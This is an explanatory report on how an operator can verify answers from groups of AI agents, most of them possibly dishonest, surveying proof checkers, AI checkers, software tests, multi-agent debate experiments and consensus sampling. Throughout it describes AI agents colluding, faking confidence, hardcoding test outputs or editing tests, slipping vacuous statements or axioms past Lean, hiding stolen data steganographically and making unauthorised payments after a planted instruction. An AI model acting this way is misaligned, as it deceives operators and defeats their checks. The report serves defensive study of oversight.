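Limiting attempts helps a lot. The operator could accept one answer per agent and test only those that at least ten agents support. If the honest agents all give the same right answer, it always qualifies, and the ninety dishonest agents can qualify at most nine wrong ones. The operator tests each of the ten candidates once. In 82% of cases, only the right answer passes, and in less than 1%, wrong answers pass while the right one fails. In the remaining cases, either nothing passes or the right answer and a wrong one both do, and the operator can abstain or investigate further. This works only if the operator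 knows that at least ten agents are honest and the question has a single right answer.

All these figures assume that q stays at 1% under attack. But a rate measured on honest mistakes may be far too low for deliberate ones, as with the factors that matched only in their last three digits.

### What checking costs

Suppose an expert charges $5 to check an answer, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, and the operator already has one answer from each agent. Checking answers in random order until one passes takes about ten checks on average, or $50. This lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 90% for an agent picked at random to 9%, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer would cost the operator more than about $62. Voting is free, but it always gives a wrong answer if the ninety dishonest agents agree on one. In that case, checking is better than voting if a wrong answer would cost more than about $55.

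When no answers exist yet, the operator must also pay for producing them. If one answer costs g, a check costs c, and a fraction a of the answers are right, then finding one that passes costs

(g + c)/(ap + (1 − a)q)

on average. A vote saves c on each answer, but those savings are worth something only if the right answer is also the most common one. And if checking an answer takes as much work as finding it, the operator might as well solve the problem independently and ignore the agents.

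An operator who cannot check every verdict could check only the close votes, which are the most likely to be wrong if agents err independently. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated when this strategy fails. In their model, nine agents vote yes or no. Each errs 20% of the time, except in the one case in ten where they all rely on the same bad evidence. A checker that errs 2% of the time can review about a quarter of the verdicts.

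If bad evidence misleads each agent 80% of the time, checking the closest votes leaves 7.9% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.1% for random checks. At 90%, checking the closest votes leaves 10.0% wrong, compared with 9.4% for random checks. In that case, 24% of unanimous votes are mistaken, so the best policy is to check those first, which leaves 6.7% of verdicts wrong. If ninety dishonest agents agree, the vote is never close, so an operator who checks only close votes would check nothing.

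### Proof checkers

Mathematical proofs allow the strongest checks. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone first has to write the proof in a formal language, breaking each argument into steps small enough for a computer to verify. Lean is the best known of these languages.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. It states roughly that waves can focus very sharply, but only briefly. According to Yang Liang's report for the Chinese news site DoNews (2026), OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day. It later released both. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle.

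Anyone can now run Lean on the proof without trusting OpenAI or its models. For a proof that Lean accepts, q is practically zero. If 99 of 100 agents sent false proofs of the conjecture, none would pass, however many attempts the agents made.

In the same announcement, OpenAI released a physics result, the existence of a mathematical theory of the force that binds quarks. Physicists, including a Nobel laureate, were still reviewing it. Such reviews depend on scarce experts. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at the First Proof problems, a set of research questions from leading mathematicians, but included no formal proofs. After hearing from experts, it could say only that at least five attempts had a high chance of being correct.

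Expert review can also miss mistakes. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups covers tens of thousands of pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while putting the classification into formal language. All the errors were minor and correctable.

Checkers also let agents that do not trust one another divide up a proof. As Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains, mathematicians can break a problem into pieces, solve them separately and combine them, confident in each one. If each of the 100 agents took on one piece, Lean would reject false proofs from the ninety dishonest agents. They could still delay the work by sending nothing useful, and the ten honest agents would then have to prove the missing pieces themselves.

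### The price of a checkable proof

Until recently, writing proofs in this form took too much work for most people. But Armstrong (2026) reports in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that, with AI help, he and his collaborators put several research results about fluids and diffusion into Lean in two or three weeks. Formalizing one of them, his own 145-page paper, took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines of code.

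Anthropic's agents took 11 days and about 13 million lines to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. By November, according to Quanta Magazine, they could do it in 30 hours. Finding new results has also become cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding solutions to all ten problems at roughly $2,000. The model then wrote a Lean proof for each.

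Whoever submits a proof can do the work of formalizing it, so that the recipient only has to run the checker. An operator could refuse to read any proof submitted without a Lean version. Dishonest agents could then waste computer time but not experts' time.

The recipient must have the proof to check it, though. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had announced on a press call a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, without publishing it. Two mathematicians working on related problems had published their proofs with Lean versions that anyone could check.

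### What a proof checker leaves to trust

Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, points out that a proof assistant shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms and assumptions used. Someone still has to check that the statement has the intended meaning.

The ternary Goldbach conjecture is the claim that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that grew to more than 500 pages, and a formal version passed checking in November 2026. If a dishonest agent had written the formal statement, it could have added the condition that the odd number must also be even. No number is both odd and even, so the statement would have been automatically true, and Lean would have accepted a very short proof of it.

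The definitions can cause the same problem. If the agent defined "prime" so that every odd number counted, it could write any odd number n as 1 + 1 + (n − 2). Lean would accept the proof too, and the final statement would look exactly like the real conjecture.

The value of q is therefore close to 1 against an agent that may write its own statement and definitions. The operator has to write the statement and definitions or read them carefully, so they become a trusted component. But the operator needs to do this only once, however many agents submit proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem takes very little reading because its statement involves only whole numbers and their powers. The local smoothing conjecture takes more, since a reader must also check how the formal version defines a wave and measures its size.

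A Lean proof may also cover less than the paper it comes with. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers about spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere but differ from it subtly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes that one such space exists. This is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but it does not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many such spaces.

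Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem can take longer than producing a proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. OpenAI also warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

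Finally, the operator has to trust the checker. A bug could let a false proof through, and an agent might add an axiom that makes the proof trivial. The operator can list the axioms that a proof uses and run the proof through a second checker written by other people. Both checks must run on a machine that the agents cannot alter.

A correct proof may still be hard to learn from. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups of researchers to make sense of them.

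### AI models as checkers

Most questions have no formal statement, so the operator may have to ask another model whether an answer is right. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested how good such a model must be. Small models answered each mathematics problem four times. If the answers differed, the checking model saw the solutions without the vote counts and judged which one was sound.

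A checker needs stronger evidence to overturn a larger majority. Agrawal and colleagues found that on school-level problems, answers with three votes out of four were right 77.8% of the time, and those with one vote were right 9.7% of the time. The odds of being right were about 32 times higher for the answer with three votes, so a checker needs p/q above 32 to overturn a three-to-one vote. Any ratio above 1 is enough to break a tie.

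Agrawal and colleagues report ratios on two sets for a model that checked its own answers, and these were only 1.6 and 1.3. A much larger model had ratios of 47.5, 11.8 and 48.9 on three sets. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly.

| How the answer was chosen | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH-500) | Indian engineering entrance exam (JEEBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
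| Majority vote | 88.5 | 56.4 | 24.0 |
| Check by the same model | 85.1 | 54.1 | 21.8 |
| Check by the larger model, with a fixed form | 93.5 | 62.3 | 27.5 |
| Check by the larger model, in its own way | 94.1 | 66.0 | 36.7 |
| Perfect check | 94.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |

Self-checking was worse than no checking. In one problem, a girl earned $4 for each lawn she mowed after the first four. The model copied this condition word for word, then approved a solution that calculated her pay using every lawn.

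In the running example, passing a check with a ratio of 1.6 would raise the chance that an answer is right from 10% to only 15%. The larger model's ratios would raise it to between 57% and 84%, still short of 95%. The fixed form, which made the larger model list every condition before giving a verdict, also rejected many right answers. It passed only 25% of them on the entrance exam.

The checks added fairly little computation. When the larger model judged in its own way, the models processed 21 to 69% more text. Skipping problems on which all four answers agreed kept this increase down, but on the entrance exam 46% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

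Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how well the larger model would solve the original problems by itself. If it could answer them better than the small models, the operator would have little reason to ask the small ones. The operator must also know that the checker is honest. A dishonest checker could approve the wrong answers and reject the right ones, and a checker picked at random from the 100 agents would be dishonest nine times in ten.

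### Combining several weak checkers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 models as checkers and combined their scores. Weighting the checkers equally does not work well, because their accuracy varies widely. An equally weighted average of ten highly ranked checkers was right 69.1% of the time, less often than the majority vote. With weights based on reliability, the combination was right 87.7% of the time.

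Their method, Weaver, estimates each checker's reliability from how often each pair of checkers agrees, mostly without known answers. If checkers make independent mistakes, two reliable ones will agree more often than two that guess, so the pattern of agreement shows which ones are reliable. Weaver needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how often the AI answers are right overall.

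It is reasonable to assume that unrelated models make mistakes independently, but not that conspirators do. If 90 of 100 checkers approved the same wrong answers, their agreement could make them look like the most reliable group. Testing them on questions with known answers would expose them only if they also lied on those questions.

Running all the checkers takes a lot of computing, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the checkers' combined score. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model kept about 98% of the accuracy and added only 0.57% to the computing needed to generate the answers. They trained it on other questions from the same set, so an operator with a new kind of task might have to train another model.

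### Checkers that share the agents' mistakes

Even honest checkers can fail together with the agents they check. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in programming tasks in *Verification Trap*. They added one misleading sentence to a task, for example that a list was sorted when it might not be, but didn't change the task itself or the hidden tests that measured success. A model then wrote 64 programs, and the model that wrote tests to choose among them saw the same misleading sentence.

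With one 32-billion-parameter model on the HumanEval+ tasks, the chosen program was correct 85.8% of the time without the sentence and 72.0% with it. For 84% of the tasks, at least one of the 64 programs was still correct. The tests often failed to identify it because the sentence also misled the test writer, which wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists. Such tests would have exposed the programs that relied on the lists being sorted.

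For a smaller model, more tests of this kind raised the share of correct choices only from 77.0% to 78.0%, and additional programs did not raise it at all. A separate check that did not depend on the misleading sentence raised it to 81.8%, and more checks of that kind raised it to 82.4%.

In the odds formula, the shared mistake raises q for the wrong answers that the agents are most likely to give. A dishonest agent could exploit this by adding a false sentence to the task description, without changing the programs or the tests. To guard against this, the operator should give the test writer the original request instead of another agent's summary.

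### Software tests

Software tests can reject good programs as well as pass bad ones. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems that developers long relied on to compare models, with tests that check whether a model has fixed each problem. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* that in February 2026 OpenAI declared the set no longer useful. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training.

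A test can reject a correct answer if it accepts only one particular solution. Suppose a task asks for an error message when a customer enters a negative quantity, and the test accepts only the original programmer's exact wording. An honest agent that writes a different but equally clear message fails. A model that has memorized the original code passes, so the test partly rewards memorization.

When agents are dishonest, the greater danger is that a test passes a bad program. Suppose the test for a program that calculates delivery charges uses three sample orders. An agent that can read the test could write a program that stores the three expected charges and gives nonsense for every other order. An agent that can also change the test could simply make it accept a bad program.

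If an agent cheats like this in 60% of its runs and the test misses every cheat, at least 60% of its passing results are worthless, even if all its other runs succeed.

The operator can make cheating harder by keeping the tests where agents can neither read nor change them, and by drawing new inputs for each submission. A program that stores three answers would then fail almost at once. If a program is wrong on 1% of all possible orders, 300 random orders will expose it 95% of the time. This assumes the operator can tell whether each charge is right, for instance by working it out from the price list. Random tests give little protection against rare faults, since a program that fails on one order in a billion would almost always pass all 300.

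## Groups of language-model agents with dishonest members

The protocols and tests described so far assume that an honest agent follows the procedure. A program written to multiply two proposed factors and reject them if the product is wrong will do so every time, but a language model may skip the multiplication, or abandon a correct answer because the other agents all gave a different one. The outcome in a group of language models therefore depends on how reliably the honest members follow the procedure as well as on what the dishonest members do.

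### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of agents a task much like choosing the hour of the switch-over. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. Each agent knows only its own starting number, so it cannot check whether anyone else's number meets that last condition.

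Even with no liars in the group, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Both models were small by current standards. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of 16. Warning agents that some of them might be dishonest, when none were, lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and doubled the time it took to agree.

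When no agent lies, an ordinary program would solve the task in one round by having every agent send its number and adopt the lowest. The failures in that case therefore come from leaving the agents to reach agreement through conversation instead of a fixed procedure.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest agents running the larger model. The groups succeeded even less often, mostly because they ran out of time, and they seldom settled on an invalid number. The researchers had instructed the liars to prevent agreement and counted a time-out as a win for them, so the results don't show that liars would fail if they tried to steer a group towards a number they wanted. The stopping rule also helped the liars. With four liars among 12 agents, the game could end without the liars' votes only if all eight honest agents voted to stop. In a group of 100 with ten honest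 agents, the honest agents could never end the game without liars' votes.

The liars also had to send everyone the same message, so they could not tell one agent 20 and another 30. Because all honest agents saw the same list of numbers, any fixed rule for choosing from it would have led them to agree, though perhaps on a liar's number. An operator can get this agreement by letting the language models propose values and having an ordinary program run the protocol.

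### Confidence reported by the sender

Other experiments use questions that have right answers. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of seven agents can withstand six bad ones, whereas the 3f + 1 bound allows only two. Their method weights answers by confidence:

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
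2. Each agent compares its score with those of the agents it can talk to, and adopts the answer of one with a higher score.
3. The group picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

One confident agent can therefore prevail over six doubtful ones. The score comes either from the agent itself or from a probe, a small program that estimates from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The table shows how often the group's answer was right with six bad agents, across seven arrangements of who could talk to whom. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and XSTest tests whether models are too cautious about harmless requests.

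| Source of the confidence score | Good agent | Six bad agents | GSM8K | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own statement | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90–100% | 20–40% |
| A probe of the model's internal activity | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% |

The bad agents in Zheng and colleagues' tests were weaker models, and nobody had told them to lie. In the first tests, they received the same instructions as the good agent, to be helpful and solve the problem step by step. For each task, Zheng and colleagues picked ten questions because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly. A perfect score on ten questions is weak evidence that a method always works, since one that works 90% of the time would get all ten right about one time in three.

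The "bad" agents often gave correct first answers. In the GSM8K test where every agent could talk to every other and stated its own confidence, 70% of first answers were correct. Even if the good agent was always right, the other six must have been right about 65% of the time.

The tests with the probe were harder in this respect, because only one first answer in seven was correct. But the researchers had trained the probe on answers they knew to be right or wrong. It also needs access to the internals of every model, so an operator could use it only on agents running on its own machines. And it might miss deliberate lies, since an agent that knows the right answer but gives another may differ internally from one that has made a mistake.

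A liar can easily defeat the version based on stated confidence by claiming a confidence of 1. If all agents can talk to one another, everyone less confident than the liar adopts its answer in step 2, so one liar among 100 agents could be enough.

### Scores given by the receiver

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this attack in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* and proposed a remedy in which agents ignore what others say about their own reliability. Each agent uses its own model to estimate how likely each answer it receives is to be correct, and scores its own answer the same way. Of the answers that score below its own, it discards the lowest, up to a fixed number F. It then reconsiders its own answer using those that remain, and repeats the process over six rounds.

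The main tests used four strong honest agents, two weak honest agents and one liar that sent wrong answers with a stated confidence of 1. F was 3, enough to discard the liar and both weak agents. The table shows how often a final majority vote of all seven was right.

| Problems | Strong model | Unreliable agents | Confidence stated by the sender | Scores given by the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
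| 100 from MATH | GPT-4o mini | 2 weak, 1 liar | 35–43% | 79–80% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 2 weak, 1 liar | 0% | 77–83% |
| HMMT 2025, a student competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 liars | 10% | 93% |

The receivers' scores protected the strong agents but did not make them more accurate. On the MATH problems, a strong agent working alone was already right about 80% of the time. On HMMT, the four strong agents had solved every problem before exchanging any messages, so an immediate vote would have been right every time, four to three. Six rounds of discussion reduced accuracy to 93%.

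None of these groups had a dishonest majority, and the method's guarantee does not cover one. The guarantee requires a network with enough connections to work even when each agent discards up to F messages. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with at least F + 1 contacts outside its group. If 100 agents can all talk to one another, splitting them into two groups of 50 gives each agent 50 outside contacts, so F can be at most 49. An honest agent that receives 90 false answers and nine honest ones would discard at most 49, leaving at least 41 false ones.

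The agent could instead discard every answer that its own model rejects. The result would then depend entirely on how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones, and Agrawal and colleagues found that small models do this poorly when they check their own work. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct messages low scores and so keep its own wrong answer. The method also requires many model calls, 91 for seven agents and 1,300 for 100.

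*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes two systems that leave the scoring to a separate panel. In BlockAgents, a leader's proposal needs a majority of the evaluators' votes. In Trusted MultiLLMN, it needs votes carrying more than two thirds of the honest members' total weight. A panel drawn at random from the 100 agents would be mostly dishonest, like the group itself.

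### Majorities of deliberate liars

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, did test a dishonest majority. Three of their five agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Every agent starts with the same credibility, and the system updates it after each question:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward).

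The reward ranges from −1 for a bad group answer to 1 for a good one. The contribution measures how much the agent influenced that answer, and η sets the learning speed. A coordinating model receives the credibility scores when it combines the agents' answers.

On GSM8K, the scores raised accuracy from 23% to 43% for a group of Llama 3.2 3B agents and from 65% to 75.5% for a group of Qwen2.5 7B agents. Results also improved in most other tests, but in one arrangement the result for Mistral 7B agents answering open research questions fell from 84% to 77%.

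This works much like Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, and it similarly requires someone to judge how good the answer was after each question. Here a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, did this. The operator has to trust that judge as well as the coordinator. The liars lied from the first question onwards, so the test does not cover agents that behave well until the stakes are high.

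*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of five agents in which three colluded, mostly using GPT-4o. The three agreed on one wrong answer and argued for it. Under attack, the group failed 28.3% of the tasks that it got right without an attack. Only 3.3% of the honest agents that started with a correct answer switched to a wrong one during the debate.

A simple vote would have gone to the liars every time, by three to two. In this system, though, the group's answer is decided by an orchestrator, a model that distributes the task and reads the final responses, and it resisted the majority in most cases. Since so few honest agents changed their minds, most of the damage probably came from the orchestrator's decisions. Like the coordinator in the credibility system, the orchestrator has to be trusted, because an attacker who controls it can make the group return any answer.

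Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* that liars who adapt to one another's arguments usually do more harm than liars who act separately. They also found that having a model check and correct messages sentence by sentence undoes much of the harm.

### When agents yield to a wrong majority

The honest agents in MADBench mostly kept their answers, but those in other experiments often gave in. Many of these experiments follow one from 1951, in which the psychologist Solomon Asch seated people among actors who all gave the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), his participants went along with the actors on about 32% of the critical trials.

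In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Família. To answer "Madrid", a model must work out that the country is Spain. An agent first answered alone. If it was right, it then read statements the researchers had scripted for three other agents, all giving the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and answered again. The researchers also repeated the test with the agent's first answer hidden from it. The table shows how often agents switched to the wrong answer.

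| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% |

The largest model was not the most independent. The kind of question also mattered, and agents of three of the four models never gave in on capital cities. When agents could not see their first answer, the two Qwen models gave in much more often, but Llama gave in less often. A system that shortens its agents' records to save space could therefore make some agents much easier to sway.

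Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity at the moment they gave the wrong answer, and in many cases could still find the middle step of the right answer, such as Spain. The signal was strong in Qwen3.5-4B, weaker in Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma, and almost absent in Llama unless its first answer was hidden. Apparent agreement in a debate can therefore hide information that points to a different answer, though this does not prove that a model still believes its original answer. Reading the internal signals did not reliably give better group answers, however. In free debates among three copies of a model, the most common stated answer after one round was at least as accurate as the answer those signals favoured.

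On medical exam questions, agents moved towards the majority almost regardless of whether it was right. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports that agents with a correct minority answer switched to the majority's answer more than half of the time. Those with a wrong minority answer switched only 5 to 19 percentage points more often. This switching hardly changed the group's accuracy, but it removed a useful warning, because disagreement can show that a question needs a human expert. An operator can keep the warning by recording every agent's answer before the discussion begins.

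People also follow their peers, but language models seem to do so more strongly. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared the two in group discussions and found that the models' revised answers followed the rest of the group more closely.

### When the answer is easy to check

Agents sometimes keep a wrong answer even when they could test it themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of usually three models logic puzzles about knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either).

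In one puzzle with exactly one spy, Rachel claims to have the same role as Violet, and Violet vouches for her. Olivia claims that exactly one of them is lying. A fourth player, Peter, makes a more complicated statement. The solution is that Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave and Peter is the spy. This takes some thought to find but is quick to check. Rachel's and Violet's statements are true, as a knight's must be, Olivia's is false, as a knave's must be, and Peter may say anything because he is the spy.

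Debate raised the share of fully correct group solutions from 17.3% to 69.3% on puzzles with four players, and from 3.3% to 36% on puzzles with eight. But teams often kept a mistake that most of their members shared. When it began a round in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30.0%, and, in one team, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 3.6%. Agents that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. All of these agents were trying to find the truth, whereas liars would have kept defending the wrong answer.

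*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) describes an agent that had a text with enough information to answer a question and also received the opinions of five other agents. Three of the five were adversarial and gave a wrong answer. The agent followed them, explaining that it was going with "the majority of the responses". This is a single example, and all the agents ran a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, so it shows only that such a failure can happen.

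### Recovering a correct minority

If a vote goes against a correct minority, the operator might still detect this from the way the agents argued. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. The final vote was two to one on 686 of them, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those (25.5%). The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions. A perfect rule for when to side with the dissenter would have raised this to 84.3%.

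Always siding with the dissenter would lower accuracy, since the dissenter is wrong three times out of four. Having another language model read the debate and decide also lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that such a judge shares the debaters' blind spots.

A small statistical program trained on 22 features of each debate worked better. These included whether the dissenter kept to its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. When the program overturned a vote and this changed whether the answer was right, it replaced a wrong answer with a right one 81.2% of the time. The program improved accuracy on all six sets of questions.

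The program learned from debates between honest models. In a group with a dishonest majority, the liars could study the same features and imitate them, for instance by bringing in a new argument every round. They could also have one liar keep dissenting with a second wrong answer. Testing the answer itself therefore protects much better than looking for a pattern that usually accompanies a correct minority.

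### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested honest agents with real checking tools against a capable, deliberately dishonest majority and measured how much the tools helped. MADBench comes closest because its agents can retrieve documents and read files, but its main measures (wrong answers, unauthorised actions and cost) do not show how often honest agents used a tool to test a liar's claim. Lee and colleagues did not study tool use. The liars in the credibility experiment were small models, and the defence relied on a judge that scored the group's answers afterwards.

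Many other studies use only one unreliable agent. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), one participant is instructed to defend a plausible wrong answer confidently. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing local checks, because its agents can pay to verify a partner's work. It measures how an agent's checking changes with the partner's record by comparing the agent with a version that has no memory of earlier games. An agent that checks less after a run of good results saves money but is exposed if the partner then starts to lie. However, the partner fails on a fixed schedule and is not part of a lying majority.

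An agent that has a tool may not use it properly. Suppose a tool is always right, but an honest agent runs it only 80% of the time, and believes a result that contradicts the majority only 90% of the time. If the agent otherwise goes along with the majority, it rejects a false majority answer in 72% of cases and accepts it in the other 28%. The effective false-pass rate is then 28% instead of zero, which is far too high for a group with nine liars per honest agent.

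The opposite mistake is to believe a tool that is wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes tests that corrupted the results of web searches, program runs and subordinate agents. Agents often adopted the false results, even on questions they had answered correctly without tools. Some noted in their reasoning that a result might be wrong but passed it on without a warning. Telling agents to verify results reduced the problem and kept most of the benefit of correct results. In a mostly dishonest group, a tool that is really another agent gives no protection, and neither does a search through documents that the liars can edit.

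Tools can also let agents do damage. Liu and colleagues found that debate often spread unauthorised actions that a single agent would not have taken. In one test, the task was only to update an address, but a planted instruction asked for a file that the agents had no permission to read. The group made an unauthorised payment, while a single agent given the same instruction did not. An honest agent therefore needs tools that let it read and test, but not necessarily permission to act on the result.

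The missing experiment could use programming tasks with tests that the agents can run but not change. Ninety capable agents would defend the same wrong program against ten honest ones, and the researchers would record how often each honest agent ran the tests and followed the result. The researchers would also have to control who could join, so that the dishonest agents could not add copies of themselves. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of such groups, that a claim that a system can withstand a certain fraction of bad agents is incomplete unless the system controls who counts as a member.

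The results would need at least two comparisons. In one, the honest agents would run the tests without hearing from anyone else, to show whether the discussion helped them. In the other, an ordinary program would run the tests and discard every answer that failed before any agent saw it. If that program did better than the ten honest agents, the operator would have no reason to leave the checking to them.

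## Combining AI models when harm cannot be detected

Tests protect the operator only if they can reveal the harm. Suppose the operator asks one of the 100 agents for a picture of a horse, and the agent is dishonest and hides a stolen credit card number in it. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking material is called steganography. An image model makes many random choices as it builds a picture, and a dishonest one can let the digits of the number, scrambled with a secret key, determine those choices. The scrambled digits look random, so the picture looks like any other. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir explain in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) that, for some of these methods, it has been proved that no feasible inspection of the picture can reveal the message without the key.

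Planted flaws in code can be just as hard to find. No procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it does something harmful. A proof checker can rule out a particular flaw if the code comes with a proof that the flaw is absent, but somebody has to think of that flaw first. Kalai and colleagues recall a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved for use in cryptography. Years later, it emerged that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in it.

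When harm cannot be detected, the operator cannot tell from an answer alone whether it is harmful, but can still compare how likely different models were to produce it. For example, a model that hides a message in a picture is far more likely than an ordinary model to produce that exact picture.

### Accepting what several models could have written

Consensus sampling, the method that Kalai and colleagues built on this idea, combines k models. The operator assumes that at least s of them are safe, meaning very unlikely to give a harmful answer, and sets a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round works as follows:

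1. The procedure picks a model at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It calculates how likely each of the k models is to give this answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.

If the procedure accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose three models can each return one of two programs, one clean and one with a hidden flaw. Two models are safe, so s is 2, and the third always returns the flawed program.

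| | Clean program | Flawed program |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 99% | 1% |
| Model 2 | 99% | 1% |
| Model 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Average of the two lowest | 49.5% | 1% |
| Average of all three | 66% | 34% |
| Chance of acceptance | 75% | 2.9% |

An operator who picked a model at random would get the flawed program 34% of the time. One round of consensus sampling returns the flawed program 1% of the time (34% × 2.9%), the clean program 49.5% of the time, and otherwise nothing. Five rounds return the flawed program 1.9% of the time and nothing 3% of the time.

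The operator has to run the models on its own machines and draw the answers with its own random numbers. If a dishonest agent reported its own probabilities, it could claim that its picture was no more likely than any other.

### Risk and abstention

The chance that one round returns a particular answer equals the average of the s lowest probabilities for that answer, because the average of all k cancels out. This can't be higher than the average probability that the s safest models give the answer. Over R rounds, the chance of a harmful answer is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In the example, the limit is 5 × 1% = 5%.

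This guarantee holds even if the safe models are a minority, and nobody has to know which models are safe or define what counts as harmful. But it is useful only if the safe models' own risk is tiny. In a talk also called *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) gave the example of models that users can trick into harmful answers perhaps 5% of the time. Multiplying that risk by ten gives about 50%, which is too high for the guarantee to be useful. The method works better against hidden messages and planted flaws, because a safe model should almost never produce them by accident.

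The guarantee against abstention requires more. Over half of the models must be safe, and their answers must overlap. To measure the overlap of several models, one takes the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each possible answer and adds these up. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models with no answers in common have an overlap of 0. Kalai and colleagues proved that the chance of abstaining is at most

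(1 − Δ/s)^R,

where Δ is the overlap of the k − s + 1 safe models that overlap most. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, this is 0.9^R, or about 12% after 20 rounds.

### Ten safe models out of 100

With ten safe models among 100, the operator sets s to 10. If each safe model gives a harmful answer once in a billion times and R is 1,000, the combined risk is at most one in a million, whatever the other ninety do.

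But the ninety dishonest models can prevent the procedure from answering by assigning zero probability to every answer that the safe models would give. The ten lowest probabilities for such an answer are then all zero, so the procedure never accepts it. It hardly ever accepts the dishonest models' own answers either, because the safe models assign them almost no probability. Ten dishonest models would be enough to block every useful answer.

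In Byzantine-protocol terms, combining models this way preserves safety but not liveness. With s set to 1, a single safe model among 100 is enough to limit the risk, so the safe ratio for that guarantee is 99. The safe ratio for the guarantee against abstention is just under 1.

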